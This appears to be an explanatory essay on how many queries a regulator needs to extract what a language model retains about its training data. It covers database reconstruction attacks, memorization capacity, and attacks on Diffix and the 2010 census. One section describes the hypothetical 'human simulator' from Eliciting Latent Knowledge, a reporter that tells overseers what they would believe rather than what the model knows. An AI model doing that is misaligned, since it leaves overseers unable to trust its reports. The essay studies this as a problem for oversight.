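# How Many Queries an Overseer Needs to Recover What a Model Knows About Its Data

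## What an overseer asks for and how the cost is counted

Developers train a language model by adjusting its parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts a large body of text well. Some information about that text stays in the parameters, and outsiders may want to find out what. For example, a regulator might look for personal data, or a publisher for its books. Such a person or institution is an *overseer*. No one can read billions of parameters the way one reads a file, so the overseer mostly asks the model questions. Each question and its answer make one *query*. Working out how many queries an overseer needs resembles an older problem in database privacy. In 2003, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that an outsider can rebuild almost all the records in a database from a limited number of roughly accurate counts.

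Europe's data protection authorities are overseers with legal powers. In September 2024 the Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data still contains personal data. The board answered in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it depends on the model. Information about people can remain "absorbed" in the parameters even when nobody designed the model to give it out. An authority may treat a model as anonymous, and so outside the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, on purpose or by accident. The authority has to consider every means that people are reasonably likely to use, including the cost and the time. A name that takes ten queries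 to obtain is therefore a different case in law from one that takes ten billion, though the board set no threshold.

### How data stays in a model, and why asking is not enough

A model needs general patterns, such as grammar and arithmetic, to predict text, but storing particulars also helps. It is hard to tell from outside which of the two a model has used. A model that gives the correct value of 2 to the power of 100 may have remembered the number from training or worked it out. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses compression to separate the two. If a good general model of English gives a sentence a probability of 1 in 2^100, encoding the sentence takes 100 bits. If the model under study gives the same sentence a probability of 1 in 2^20, encoding it takes only 20 bits, so that model holds 80 bits about the sentence beyond general knowledge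 of the language.

Information of this kind may not show up in a model's answers. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why with a thought experiment. An AI runs a vault that protects a diamond, and part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera, the AI needs information about the tampering to predict the faked picture accurately, so that information must be in the model. The humans see only the picture, which shows a diamond. They therefore train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really in the room, using situations simple enough that they are sure of the right answers.

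Two very different reporters pass this training. A *direct translator* converts the model's own information into human terms. A *human simulator* outputs what it predicts a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers to the training questions if the human labelers make no mistakes, so the data do not favor the direct translator. Any labeling mistake favors the human simulator, which copies it. Their answers differ only when people cannot tell what happened, and the overseer wanted a reporter for those cases.

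This is a worst-case argument, and Christiano and colleagues did not show that any existing model behaves like a human simulator. But if a model's answers depend only on what the questioner would believe, no number of queries will reveal anything else the model knows.

What a model stores and what it states can also differ without anything resembling deceit. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 factual questions, such as who a person's spouse is or who wrote a book, to three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared two ways of ranking right answers above wrong ones. The external way used only the probabilities that the model gave to tokens, the word pieces it reads and writes. The internal way used a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's *hidden states*, the numbers inside it at one layer while it processes a text. The probe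 ranked answers better in all three models, by 40 percent on average, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. However, Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on some 2,000 questions whose answers they knew, and an overseer may not have such a set.

### The overseer in the attacker's place

In database privacy, a curator holds records about people and answers questions about groups of them, while an attacker chooses questions to learn about individuals. To apply the results to models, we treat the overseer as the attacker and the model as the curator, so an outcome that privacy researchers count as a breach is a success for the overseer.

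Regulators already use privacy attacks to audit models. CNIL, the French data protection authority, is building a software library with three partners that turns published attacks into standard, affordable audit tests. It announced the 18-month project in CNIL's *PANAME* (2025). All but one of the tests that it recommends to developers in CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) began as attacks. The exception measures how much a model's architecture can memorize.

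The correspondence is still an analogy, and its conditions need checking case by case. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, notes that machine learning has no formal framework for reconstruction in the style of Dinur and Nissim, although other researchers have proved some bounds on the risk. Dinur and Nissim assume that every answer is a true count plus an error that never exceeds a fixed bound. A language model comes with no such guarantee and can be wrong by any amount. The curator also has every record on file, whereas a model retains only some of the information in its data, so a sensible question about the data may have no answer in the parameters. A curator adds noise to protect the people in the data, and differential privacy limits how much any answer can reveal about one record. A human simulator's error instead leans toward what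 the questioner already believes, and averaging over many answers will not remove it.

An overseer such as a regulator has an advantage over an attacker because it can ask the developer for the training data. Domingo-Ferrer points out that an outsider who extracts a plausible record from a model has no objective criterion for deciding whether it was in that data. A regulator can also ask for more than the model's text. The application form in CNIL's *Appel à manifestation d’intérêt (AMI)* (2026), a call for organizations to try out the audit library, includes questions about access to a model's internal scores, its prediction error and its gradients (the directions in which training would change the parameters).

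Domingo-Ferrer concludes that attacks on models work less well in real conditions than the research literature suggests. That is good for privacy but makes oversight harder, and it makes a failed search hard to interpret. The EDPB warns that a model that withstands the well-known attacks has shown resistance only to those attacks, and CNIL warns that a quick test that produces no training text does not rule out memorization.

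### Everything, one fact or one claim

How much querying an overseer must do depends first on how much the overseer wants to learn. Suppose a developer trained a model on a table that lists each person's birth year (100 possible values), postcode (1,000) and income band (10), which allows a million different records. Suppose also that the overseer has a reliable *membership test*, which checks whether a given record was in the table. The overseer needs a million tests to recover the whole table, ten to find the income band of someone whose birth year and postcode are already known, and one to check whether a particular complete record was in the table.

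The million comes from multiplying the numbers of possible values, and Domingo-Ferrer uses it to show where exhaustive search stops working. Finding an item that contains 64 bits of information is as hard as guessing a 64-bit cryptographic key, which is computationally infeasible. A paragraph of ordinary prose usually contains well over 64 bits, so no overseer will find memorized text by trying every possible paragraph. The ten-test search is more realistic. CNIL describes a version in which the tester submits a person's partial profile with an income of €20,000, then with €80,000, and checks which income produces the higher confidence in the model's output.

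Real membership tests are far from reliable, however. Morris and colleagues used the simplest kind, which classes a text as training data if the model predicts it with an error below some cutoff. In all their comparisons on text, this test worked better than trying to make the model reproduce its training passages. It sometimes scored 0.97, on a scale where 0.5 is chance, with models that reproduced no passage at all. But the score fell as the training set grew relative to the model, and their fitted curve reaches chance at around 100 training tokens per parameter. They cite a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. For an average text in such a model's training data, this test is useless, however few queries it takes. The test may still work on repeated or unusual texts, because averages do not describe them.

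### What one answer can carry

We also have to account for the kind of answer each query returns. A database typically returns a count, while a language model returns a *sampled answer*, which is text produced by drawing each token at random from the model's predicted probabilities. Some providers also allow a *likelihood query*, in which the overseer supplies a text and gets back the probability the model assigns to it. An overseer with access to the model's internals can also read its hidden states.

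These answers differ enormously in size, and size sets a hard limit. Suppose the overseer wants to recover B bits and each answer can carry at most b bits. Then:

**number of queries ≥ B / b**

The proof is by counting. A b-bit answer has 2^b possible values, so q answers have at most 2^(qb) possible combinations. To tell 2^B possible datasets apart, the overseer needs at least 2^B combinations, so qb must be at least B. This holds even if the overseer chooses each question based on earlier answers.

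Suppose an overseer wants to recover n yes-or-no facts and knows nothing about them beforehand. If the answers are also yes or no, then B is n, b is 1, and the overseer needs n queries, or 1,000 for 1,000 facts. If each answer is instead a count between 0 and 1,000, it carries just under 10 bits, and the minimum falls to 101 queries. Tolerating mistakes also lowers the minimum. An overseer who wants only 95 percent of the 1,000 facts right needs at least 714 yes-or-no answers. Prior knowledge reduces B. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) works this out for the year an institution was founded. If the year is between 1500 and 2025, there are about 500 candidates, and identifying the exact one takes about 9 bits.

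For a whole language model, B is the amount of information its parameters can hold. Morris and colleagues measured this by training small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. They enlarged the dataset until the number of memorized bits stopped rising, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. The averages were 3.51 for parameters stored in 16 bits and 3.83 for parameters stored in 32. At 3.6 bits, a model of 8 billion parameters holds 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, that is one bit for every 520 tokens. Recovering "everything" from such a model therefore means recovering only the tiny part of its training data that it retained.

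The table shows 28.8 billion bits divided by the maximum number of bits each kind of answer could carry. The calculation assumes a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, which gives 17 bits per token, and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

| Answer | Most bits per answer | Fewest queries |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 28.8 billion |
| Count from 0 to 1,000 | about 10 | 2.9 billion |
| Probability at 16-bit precision | 16 | 1.8 billion |
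| Sampled text of 1,000 tokens | 17,000 | 1.7 million |
| Hidden state, 16 bits per number | 65,536 | 440,000 |

At a thousand queries a second, the yes-or-no questions would take eleven months.

The figure of 28.8 billion bits is uncertain because the models in the capacity experiment had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, and applying the result to 8 billion means extrapolating at least 400-fold. Other measurements are lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which they estimate is enough for a 7-billion-parameter model to hold more than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per parameter in an experiment with random labels. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found between 0.5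 and 1 on random binary sequences, but they counted only sequences that the model predicted with 90 percent accuracy, which leaves out partial memories.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, argue that transformers can store more than earlier experiments found, because the experimenters trained too briefly and tuned too little. In their own tests, on up to 49,920 random facts, the number of facts that a one-layer model could memorize grew exponentially with its width, much faster than a fixed number of bits per parameter would allow. Nobody has shown that this growth continues at the size of commercial models, and it cannot continue forever, because a parameter stored in 16 bits holds at most 16 bits. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the minimum number of yes-or-no queries could therefore be anywhere from 4 billion to 128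 billion. It could be even lower for a model trained on real text, which uses part of its capacity for general patterns.

Whatever the right value of B, the division gives only a lower bound on the number of queries. It assumes that each answer is correct and as informative as its length permits, and that no two answers overlap. Real answers fall far short of this. Most of a fluent sentence is predictable from its opening words, and some of the rest is random variation from sampling. Refusals carry almost no information, and Li finds that they can hide tens of percentage points of a model's factual accuracy. An overseer also doesn't know how the parameters encode the model's knowledge, so it can't ask the ideal questions.

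Even for a single fact, an overseer can need far more queries than the theoretical minimum. Picking out one person among a billion takes 30 bits, which fit in two tokens, so one short sampled answer could in principle identify somebody's spouse. Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers to each of their questions. For 9 percent of the questions, the right answer never appeared, although the probe on the hidden states ranked it above every wrong candidate.

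## Recovering a table of yes-or-no facts from noisy counts

Dinur and Nissim worked with a very simple dataset of n records, one per person. Each record contains identifying data that the overseer already has, such as birth date, postcode and sex, and a single secret bit, for example 1 if the person has diabetes and 0 if not. The overseer wants to recover the column of secret bits. The curator answers only *counting queries*, which are questions about how many people with a given property have a 1.

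The property can involve only the known data, so "How many people born before 1980 have diabetes?" is a valid query. Write z₁ to zₙ for the known data and s₁ to sₙ for the secret bits, and let φ be a rule that gives 1 for people with the property and 0 for everyone else. Then:

**true answer = φ(z₁)s₁ + φ(z₂)s₂ + … + φ(zₙ)sₙ**

In *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks*, Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues (2020) stress that the overseer cannot ask about anyone by name. But if no two people have the same known data, the overseer can get a count over any subset of people by asking about a property that only its members have.

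Two counts that each combine many people can together reveal a fact about one person. *What is Aggregate?* (2021), a textbook chapter that grew out of a course by Jonathan Ullman and Adam Smith, gives the example of an employer that asks its health insurer how many employees who joined before December 10 have lupus, and then how many who joined before December 11. If the answers are 417 and 418, and only one person joined on December 10, that person has lupus. The insurer would not prevent this by refusing to release small counts, because both counts are large.

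### Exact counts

An overseer who asks about one person at a time needs n queries for n records, which is the minimum for up to three records but not for four. Erdős and Rényi (1963), in *On Two Problems of Information Theory*, treated the problem as a puzzle about coins. Some coins are false and lighter than the rest, and a scale gives the exact weight of any group, which reveals how many false coins are in it. Three weighings are enough for four coins.

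In terms of records, let the bits be b₁ to b₄ and ask for the counts over records {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} and {2,3,4}:

- A = b₁ + b₂ + b₄
- B = b₁ + b₃ + b₄
- C = b₂ + b₃ + b₄

The three answers add up to 2(b₁ + b₂ + b₃) + 3b₄. The first term is always even, so the total is odd exactly when b₄ is 1. Subtracting b₄ from each answer leaves the pair sums b₁ + b₂, b₁ + b₃ and b₂ + b₃. Half their total is b₁ + b₂ + b₃, and subtracting any pair sum from this gives the bit missing from that pair. Each step has only one possible result, so no two tables give the same three answers.

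Suppose the answers are 2, 3 and 2. Their sum is 7, which is odd, so b₄ is 1. Subtracting b₄ from each answer gives the pair sums 1, 2 and 1, and half their total is 2. So b₃ = 2 − 1 = 1, b₂ = 2 − 2 = 0 and b₁ = 2 − 1 = 1. The table is 1, 0, 1, 1.

An overseer could split a large table into groups of four and use 3n/4 counts, or 7,500 for 10,000 records. Larger designs do much better. Bshouty (2009), in *Optimal Algorithms for the Coin Weighing Problem with a Spring Scale*, gives the general result. When the overseer fixes all the questions in advance and n is large, the number of exact counts needed is about

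**2n / log₂ n**

Erdős and Rényi, and independently Moser, proved that fewer counts are not enough. Lindström, and independently Cantor and Mills, found designs that reach this limit, and a computer can decode the answers quickly. For 10,000 records the formula gives about 1,500 counts, or one for every six or seven bits, but it is accurate only for very large n. A simple design described by Bshouty uses 2,048 counts for up to 11,264 records.

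Dividing the information wanted by the most that one answer can carry gives a minimum of 753 counts for 10,000 records, about half of what the formula requires. The proof by Erdős and Rényi explains the gap. In nearly all tables, about half the people in any large subset have a 1, give or take a number on the order of √n. The answers therefore usually fall within a narrow range, and each carries only about half the bits it could.

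Recovering the table takes fewer counts when the facts are rare. If only d of the n bits are 1 and the overseer can choose each question based on earlier answers, Bshouty's method needs about 2d·log(n/d)/log d counts. For 100 ones among 10,000 records, this is 200 counts, plus smaller terms.

These designs have almost no tolerance for error. Suppose the curator in the four-record example reports 2, 2 and 2 instead of 2, 3 and 2. The answers now sum to an even number, so the overseer concludes that b₄ is 0 and decodes the table as 1, 1, 1, 0. Changing one answer by 1 makes two of the four decoded bits wrong, and the overseer has no sign of the error.

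### All the counts, each roughly right

Dinur and Nissim's first theorem applies when the curator may add an error of up to αn to every answer. The overseer asks for the counts over all 2ⁿ subsets and picks any table whose counts are all within αn of the answers. At least one such table exists, because the true one qualifies. The theorem is that any such table differs from the true one in at most 4αn bits.

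Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, give a short proof that uses only two of the 2ⁿ counts:

1. Take the subset of people whose true bit is 1. The true count over this subset is its full size. The count from the overseer's table is lower by one for each person wrongly marked 0.
2. Both counts are within αn of the curator's answer, so they are at most 2αn apart. At most 2αn people are therefore wrongly marked 0.
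3. Now take the subset of people whose true bit is 0. The true count is zero, and the count from the overseer's table is the number of people wrongly marked 1. By the same reasoning, this is at most 2αn.
4. Together, that makes at most 4αn wrong bits.

The overseer cannot ask for just these two counts, because knowing which subsets they cover would mean knowing the table already. Asking for every count ensures that both are included.

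If each answer about 10,000 records can be off by up to 500, or 5 percent of the records, the overseer gets at most 2,000 bits wrong. At least 80 percent are therefore right, compared with about half from guessing. The guarantee is no better than guessing once the error reaches 12.5 percent. *What is Aggregate?* also describes the theorem from the curator's side. To keep the overseer from getting more than 60 percent of the bits right, the curator must give one or more answers that are off by at least 10 percent of the number of records. An error that large would make a count useless for most purposes.

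The theorem needs no assumption about how the bits are distributed or how the curator chooses the errors. But applying it takes too much work to be practical, since 2^10,000 is a number with 3,011 digits.

### Far fewer counts, much more accurate

Dinur and Nissim's second theorem lowers the number of queries to a practical level. The overseer asks about random subsets, tossing a coin for each person to decide whether to include them. The original attack used on the order of n·log²n counts, and later work reduced this to O(n), at most a fixed multiple of n.

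To avoid comparing all 2ⁿ tables, the overseer uses *linear programming*, a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy linear constraints. The overseer treats each unknown bit as a number between 0 and 1 and turns each answer into a constraint, such as "the numbers for these people add up to between 2,490 and 2,510". A computer finds numbers that meet all the constraints, and the overseer rounds each one to 0 or 1. With errors of at most αn, this recovers all but O(α²n²) of the bits, which means the number of wrong bits is at most a fixed multiple of the square of the error limit.

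This works only if the error is well below √n, which is 100 for 10,000 records. Suppose a table has 2,000 wrong bits, half of them wrongly 1 and half wrongly 0. A random subset contains about half of these mistakes, and the two kinds largely cancel out, so the count from the wrong table typically differs from the true count by about √2,000/2, or 22. If the curator's errors are never more than 5, some of the random counts will rule out this table. Errors as large as 500 could hide that difference, and even the difference of 50 that is typical when all 10,000 bits are wrong.

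*What is Aggregate?* gives a proof for 20n random counts, though it only sketches why the 1 in 10 chance in the first step holds:

1. Take any table with at least 256α²n² wrong bits. Each random count has at least a 1 in 10 chance of differing from the true count by more than 4αn, which is enough to rule the table out.
2. The chance that all 20n counts fail to rule it out is at most 0.9^(20n), which is less than 2^(−2n).
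3. There are at most 2ⁿ such tables, so the chance that any of them survives is at most 2ⁿ × 2^(−2n) = 2^(−n).

This proof applies to an overseer who compares all the tables. The chapter gives the same bound for the linear program, up to a logarithmic factor.

Dwork and Yekhanin (2008), in *New Efficient Attacks on Statistical Disclosure Control Mechanisms*, replaced the random subsets with designed ones and needed only n counts. They label each record with a binary number, and each query covers the records whose labels have an even number of 1s in a chosen set of digits. A Fourier transform decodes the answers in about n·log n steps, compared with about n⁵·log⁴n in the worst case for the original linear program. It estimates every bit, with a total squared error of at most a fixed multiple of the squared error in the answers. Rounding gives a wrong bit only where an estimate is off by a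 half or more, so this bound also limits the number of wrong bits. Dwork, Smith and colleagues state a version with 2n counts and at most 16α²n² wrong bits.

The table shows the largest number of wrong bits that each result allows for 10,000 records. A dash means the guarantee is no better than guessing.

| Counts | Error 1 | Error 5 | Error 10 | Error 100 | Error 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2^10,000 | 4 | 20 | 40 | 400 | 2,000 |
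| 200,000 random | 256 | – | – | – | – |
| 20,000 designed | 16 | 400 | 1,600 | – | – |

These are guarantees, and an actual attack may do better. The constants in the middle row are especially loose, according to the chapter. Still, the guarantees require high accuracy. If half the bits are 1, a typical count over half the records is about 2,500, so an error of 10 is 0.4 percent.

More queries help only a little. Dwork, Smith and colleagues report that the tolerable error grows in proportion to √(n·log(m/n)), where m is the number of random counts and lies between 1.1n and 2ⁿ. Going from 20,000 counts to 100 million raises the tolerable error less than fourfold.

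### Accurate answers from half the records

No cleverer method could do much better. Suppose the curator secretly deletes a random half of the records, then answers each query by counting within the remaining half and doubling the result. The answers do not depend on the deleted bits, so no overseer can recover them. At best, the overseer finds all 5,000 remaining bits and guesses the others, which gives 7,500 of the 10,000 right on average, so no method can reliably reach 80 percent.

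Yet the answers look accurate. With 10,000 records, a doubled count is typically off by 50 or less, and a standard bound on random sampling puts the chance of an error above 500 at less than 1 in 10²¹. If the overseer fixed 10²⁰ queries in advance, the curator could therefore answer them all and probably keep every error below 500. An overseer who asks all 2^10,000 queries can get 80 percent of the bits from answers with errors of up to 500, but one who asks 10²⁰ cannot, so the enormous number of queries is partly unavoidable. Cohen and colleagues make this argument for general n.

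The same trick shows that the √n limit is close to the best possible. On 200,000 random counts, the curator would almost certainly keep every error below 300. So no method that uses 200,000 counts can recover the table when errors can be as large as 300, however much computing power the overseer has.

Deleting half the records does not protect privacy in any reasonable sense, because everyone in the remaining half is still exposed. An overseer cannot conclude from accurate answers about a group that the curator still holds the individual records. It is plausible, though not proven, that a language model could also give good statistics about a group while retaining nothing about most of its members.

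### When some answers are simply wrong

Both of Dinur and Nissim's theorems need every answer to stay within the error bound. *The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding* (Dwork, McSherry and Talwar, 2007) allows some answers to be wrong by any amount. In its main result, the overseer asks for weighted sums of the bits instead of plain counts, with weights drawn at random from a normal distribution. A linear program then finds the table that minimizes the total absolute difference between the answers the table would give and the curator's. A very inaccurate answer only adds to this total, whereas it could rule out the true table under the earlier rule that every answer had to fit.

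This method works as long as fewer than 23.9 percent of the answers are arbitrarily wrong. If the other answers are exact, the overseer recovers every bit. If they have small errors, the number of wrong bits is again at most a fixed multiple of the squared error.

The figure of 23.9 percent comes from the shape of the normal distribution. A dishonest curator who wants the overseer to settle on a particular false table does best by falsifying the answers on which that table and the true one differ most. With normally distributed weights, the largest 23.9 percent of the differences make up half of their total. A curator who falsifies more than that can make any false table fit better than the true one.

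The method tolerates more wrong answers when the errors are less strategic. If the choice of which queries get wrong answers doesn't depend on the weights in those queries, almost half the answers can be wrong. If the errors are also random and equally likely to be too high or too low, almost any share below 100 percent can be wrong. An overseer of a language model can't assume either condition holds, because a model may be wrong in the same direction on many related questions.

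With 10 percent of the answers wrong, the proof's formula requires about 2,300 queries per record, or 23 million for 10,000 records. Far fewer may be enough in practice. In earlier experiments, Donoho corrected error rates of nearly 30 percent with two queries per record, and Candès and colleagues corrected 35 percent with four. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar think those rates exceed their threshold because nobody had chosen the errors to match the queries.

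An overseer with unlimited computing time can recover nearly all the bits when just over half of the answers are accurate. If 60 percent are accurate, about 22 queries per record are enough. This isn't possible when only half are accurate. Dwork and Yekhanin describe a curator who answers half the queries from the true table and half from a copy with every bit flipped, so that no overseer could tell a table of all 0s from a table of all 1s. Below half, the overseer can still narrow the possibilities to a few tables. If a third of the answers are accurate, the method of Dwork, McSherry and Talwar can produce three candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. An overseer who already knows some of the bits might be able to tell which.

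*Algorithms for the Coin Weighing Problems with the Presence of Noise* (Bshouty and Mazzawi, 2011) adapts the designs that need few exact counts so that they tolerate some errors. The adapted designs still use on the order of n/log n counts, and they recover every bit even if up to n^c answers are wrong or missing, for any constant c below 1. This is a vanishing share of the answers as n grows, but the missing answers can include questions that a curator refuses to answer.

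### Finding a single bit

Dwork and Yekhanin point out that in all the attacks on noisy answers described so far, the overseer has to ask a number of queries proportional to n before learning anything, and then learns almost everything at once. Often an overseer wants only one fact about one person. If every answer were reliable, a single query about that person would be enough, but the curator may answer that query falsely.

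Dwork and Yekhanin get around this by never asking it. Their queries are again weighted sums of the bits, this time with whole-number weights from 0 to p − 1, where p is a prime number that the overseer chooses. The attack has three steps:

1. The overseer writes down the query of interest, with a weight of (p − 1)/2 on the target person and 0 on everyone else. Its true answer is (p − 1)/2 if the bit is 1, and 0 otherwise.
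2. The overseer draws a random curve through this query in the space of all possible queries, and sends the curator the p − 1 other points on the curve. Each of them on its own looks like a random list of weights.
3. The overseer divides each answer by p and keeps the remainder. Along the curve, the true remainders follow a quadratic formula. The overseer searches for the quadratic that comes close to more than half of the answers, and uses it to calculate the answer to the query that was never sent.

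The number of queries depends on how many answers are bad, not on the size of the dataset. If 75 percent of all possible queries get an answer within 5 of the truth, then p = 331 is large enough, and 330 queries find the bit with at least 75 percent probability, whether the dataset has ten thousand records or a billion. Repeating the attack 80 times and taking the majority result reduces the risk of a mistake to below 1 percent and takes 26,400 queries in total.

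The attack applies only to curators who answer enough of any such set of queries accurately. This includes anyone who publishes a fixed set of tables or an artificial dataset that gives accurate answers to well over half of all possible queries. Dwork and Yekhanin say the weakest aspect of the result is how accurate the good answers have to be. In the example, they must be within 5 of the truth, although the sums can reach 3.3 million for 10,000 records.

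A curator can also defeat the attack by flipping the target's bit in the stored table and answering every query accurately from the altered table, so that the overseer recovers the false bit. The attacks on the whole table have a similar weakness whenever answers may contain errors. Their guarantees allow some wrong bits without limiting which ones, so an overseer could recover 99 percent of a table and still be wrong about the one person it needs to know about.

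### Which questions work

A set of questions, however large, allows reconstruction only if any two tables that differ in many places have clearly different answers to at least one question. Dwork, Smith and colleagues explain why. If the answers for two very different tables never differ by more than 2αn, the curator can answer each question with the midpoint between them. Those answers are within αn of the truth for both tables, so no method can determine which table is real.

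Histograms fail this test. If the overseer can ask only how many people in each age band have diabetes, swapping the bits of two people in the same band doesn't change any answer. Threshold questions, such as how many people born before a given date have diabetes, also fail once there is a little noise. Suppose the bits, in order of birth, are 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. A table with 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on is wrong about everybody, but every threshold count differs by at most 1 between the two tables.

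The overseer needs far fewer attributes if its questions can combine them. Cohen and colleagues give the example of counting people with blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August. If each question can use only one known attribute, reconstruction takes about as many attributes as there are records. By contrast, 142 attributes form more than 10,000 pairs. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved that the total number of counts that combine attributes only has to exceed a fixed multiple of n.

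Their results also cover logistic regression, so the step from databases to models is proven for this kind of model. A logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome, here the secret bit, from known attributes, with one coefficient for each attribute. When the fit is exact, the predicted probabilities, weighted by any one attribute, add up to the same total as the secret bits weighted by that attribute. Anyone who has the coefficients and the known data can calculate this total and so learn a weighted sum of the secret bits. Each coefficient is therefore equivalent to one query. This result requires training to reach the exact minimum of a simple error function, which developers of language models do not achieve.

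### The conditions for reconstruction

The guarantees for noisy counts rest on four assumptions, and a language model may not meet any of them:

- The dataset is fixed. All the answers have to describe the same n bits. If a developer updates a model partway through an audit, the earlier and later answers may no longer fit a single table.
- The error is bounded, either on every answer or on a large enough share of them. Language models come with no such guarantee.
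- The overseer knows the identifying data, and it tells the records apart. Dwork, McSherry and Talwar note that careful use of hash functions, which turn data into short codes, can relax this. The overseer recovers bits for coded records and may find out later whom they belong to. The secret bit can also stand for membership. In that case the overseer starts with a list of n candidates, such as book titles, and recovers which of them are in the dataset.
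- The overseer can choose subsets freely and get a count for each. Published census tables and Diffix, a commercial query system, restrict this choice, although researchers have attacked both. With a language model the problem is more basic. Someone can type in a list of 5,000 names and ask how many of these people have diabetes, but nothing guarantees that the model will add up 5,000 separate facts to produce its answer.

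## Attacks on real data releases: Diffix and the 2010 US census

Researchers recovered individual records from both Diffix and the 2010 US census, even though Diffix accepts only some kinds of queries and the Census Bureau publishes a fixed set of tables.

### Diffix: describing a subset without listing it

The startup Aircloak designed Diffix to stand between an analyst and a sensitive database. The analyst writes a counting query in a restricted version of SQL, a common database language, and Diffix returns the count plus random noise. Aircloak reported that CNIL had judged that Diffix met GDPR standards for anonymity. Between December 2017 and May 2018, the company offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks. Cohen and Nissim (2019) describe their successful attack in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*.

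Diffix always adds the same noise to the same question, so repeating a question doesn't average the noise out. Rewording the question doesn't remove it either, because part of the noise depends only on which records the query covers. Diffix also adds a layer of noise for every condition in the query. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (Cohen, Nikolov, Schutzman and colleagues, 2020) explains how this blocks the textbook attack. The obvious way to ask about a random half of the records is to list them, and each listed record counts as a condition. If each condition adds noise with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of 1, then listing 5,000 people out of 10,000 produces noise with a standard deviation of about 71, which is too close to the √n limit of 100.

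Cohen and Nissim therefore needed short rules that would each pick out a random-looking half of the records. They built these rules from the digits of the client numbers. One rule doubles the client number, raises the result to the power 0.7, and includes the client if the third digit after the decimal point is below 5. The query counts client 2744, whose result is 414.562, but not client 2745, whose result is 414.668. The rule uses only one condition, however many clients it covers. By combining 25 multipliers, 14 exponents, five digit positions and two versions of the digit test, they obtained 3,500 different queries.

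They attacked a table of 827 loans from a Czech bank. They knew the client numbers and wanted to learn one bit about each loan, which was whether it had a particular status. They made 3,500 queries on each of four groups of 73, 110, 130 and 142 loans, or 25 to 48 queries per loan. The noise had a standard deviation of 4. A linear program that tolerates some very wrong answers recovered all 455 bits.

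This perfect score comes from a reanalysis after the contest. The original linear program also required every answer's error to be within five standard deviations. It recovered the two smaller groups perfectly, but got only 95 percent of the bits right in the group of 130 and 75 percent in the group of 142. In the last group, adding queries made the result worse. Cohen and Nissim traced the problem to rounding. Large client numbers raised to high powers seemed to need more digits than Diffix could handle, which introduced errors that the program did not allow for. When they left out the queries with the highest powers, the remaining 2,000 queries were enough to recover all 142 bits. More queries could also lower the accuracy of a language model's overseer if the model applies a description differently from how the overseer meant it.

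Cohen and Nissim also simulated how many queries such an attack needs. With 100 records and noise of 4, average accuracy passed 95 percent at 1,150 queries and 99 percent at 2,050. With 2,550 queries, average accuracy fell below 95 percent once the noise reached 7. Another simulation did not assume that the attacker knew the client numbers. From 3,500 queries about 100 possible numbers, the linear program found 11 of the 12 that were in the table and wrongly included none.

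Aircloak responded by banning mathematical functions on columns that identify individuals. In 2020 Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman got around the ban on a table of taxi rides. They applied similar arithmetic to the latitude of the pickup point, whose last four decimals are practically random, and recovered how passengers had paid with more than 95 percent accuracy. They also recovered nine-digit social security numbers, working one digit at a time because each digit has only ten possible values while the whole number has a billion. They got the whole number right for about 90 percent of the rows. Aircloak then banned arithmetic inside rounding functions as well. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* points out that there may still be other ways to extract randomness from the data.

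An overseer of a language model also has to describe subsets, but can't be sure the model's answer is about the subset described, whether the model is given a rule or a list of names. Diffix found the clients a rule covered and counted them before adding noise, so each answer was about those clients. A model may answer more sensibly when given a natural description such as "people born in Ohio before 1980", but the answer could then come from general knowledge about Ohio, and natural groups don't overlap the way random subsets do.

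### The census: five billion answers to somebody else's questions

The 2010 census counted 308,745,538 people, and the Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics about them. Many of these statistics describe a single census block, the smallest area the Bureau uses. Inhabited blocks have about 50 residents on average. Each published table amounts to a set of counting queries with their answers, and outsiders cannot add queries of their own. An overseer who receives only the test results a developer chooses to release is in a similar position.

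Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested what these answers reveal. All of them were Bureau employees or contractors at the time. They used 34 of the 180 sets of tables, which contain about 5 billion independent statistics, or 16 per person. From these they tried to recover everyone's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not).

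The Bureau had added no noise to the counts, but it had swapped some households between locations before producing the tables. With ages grouped into bands, the swapped file matches the real responses for 96 percent of people overall, but for only 74 percent in blocks with fewer than ten residents. Because the tables describe the swapped file, the attack could at best recover that file.

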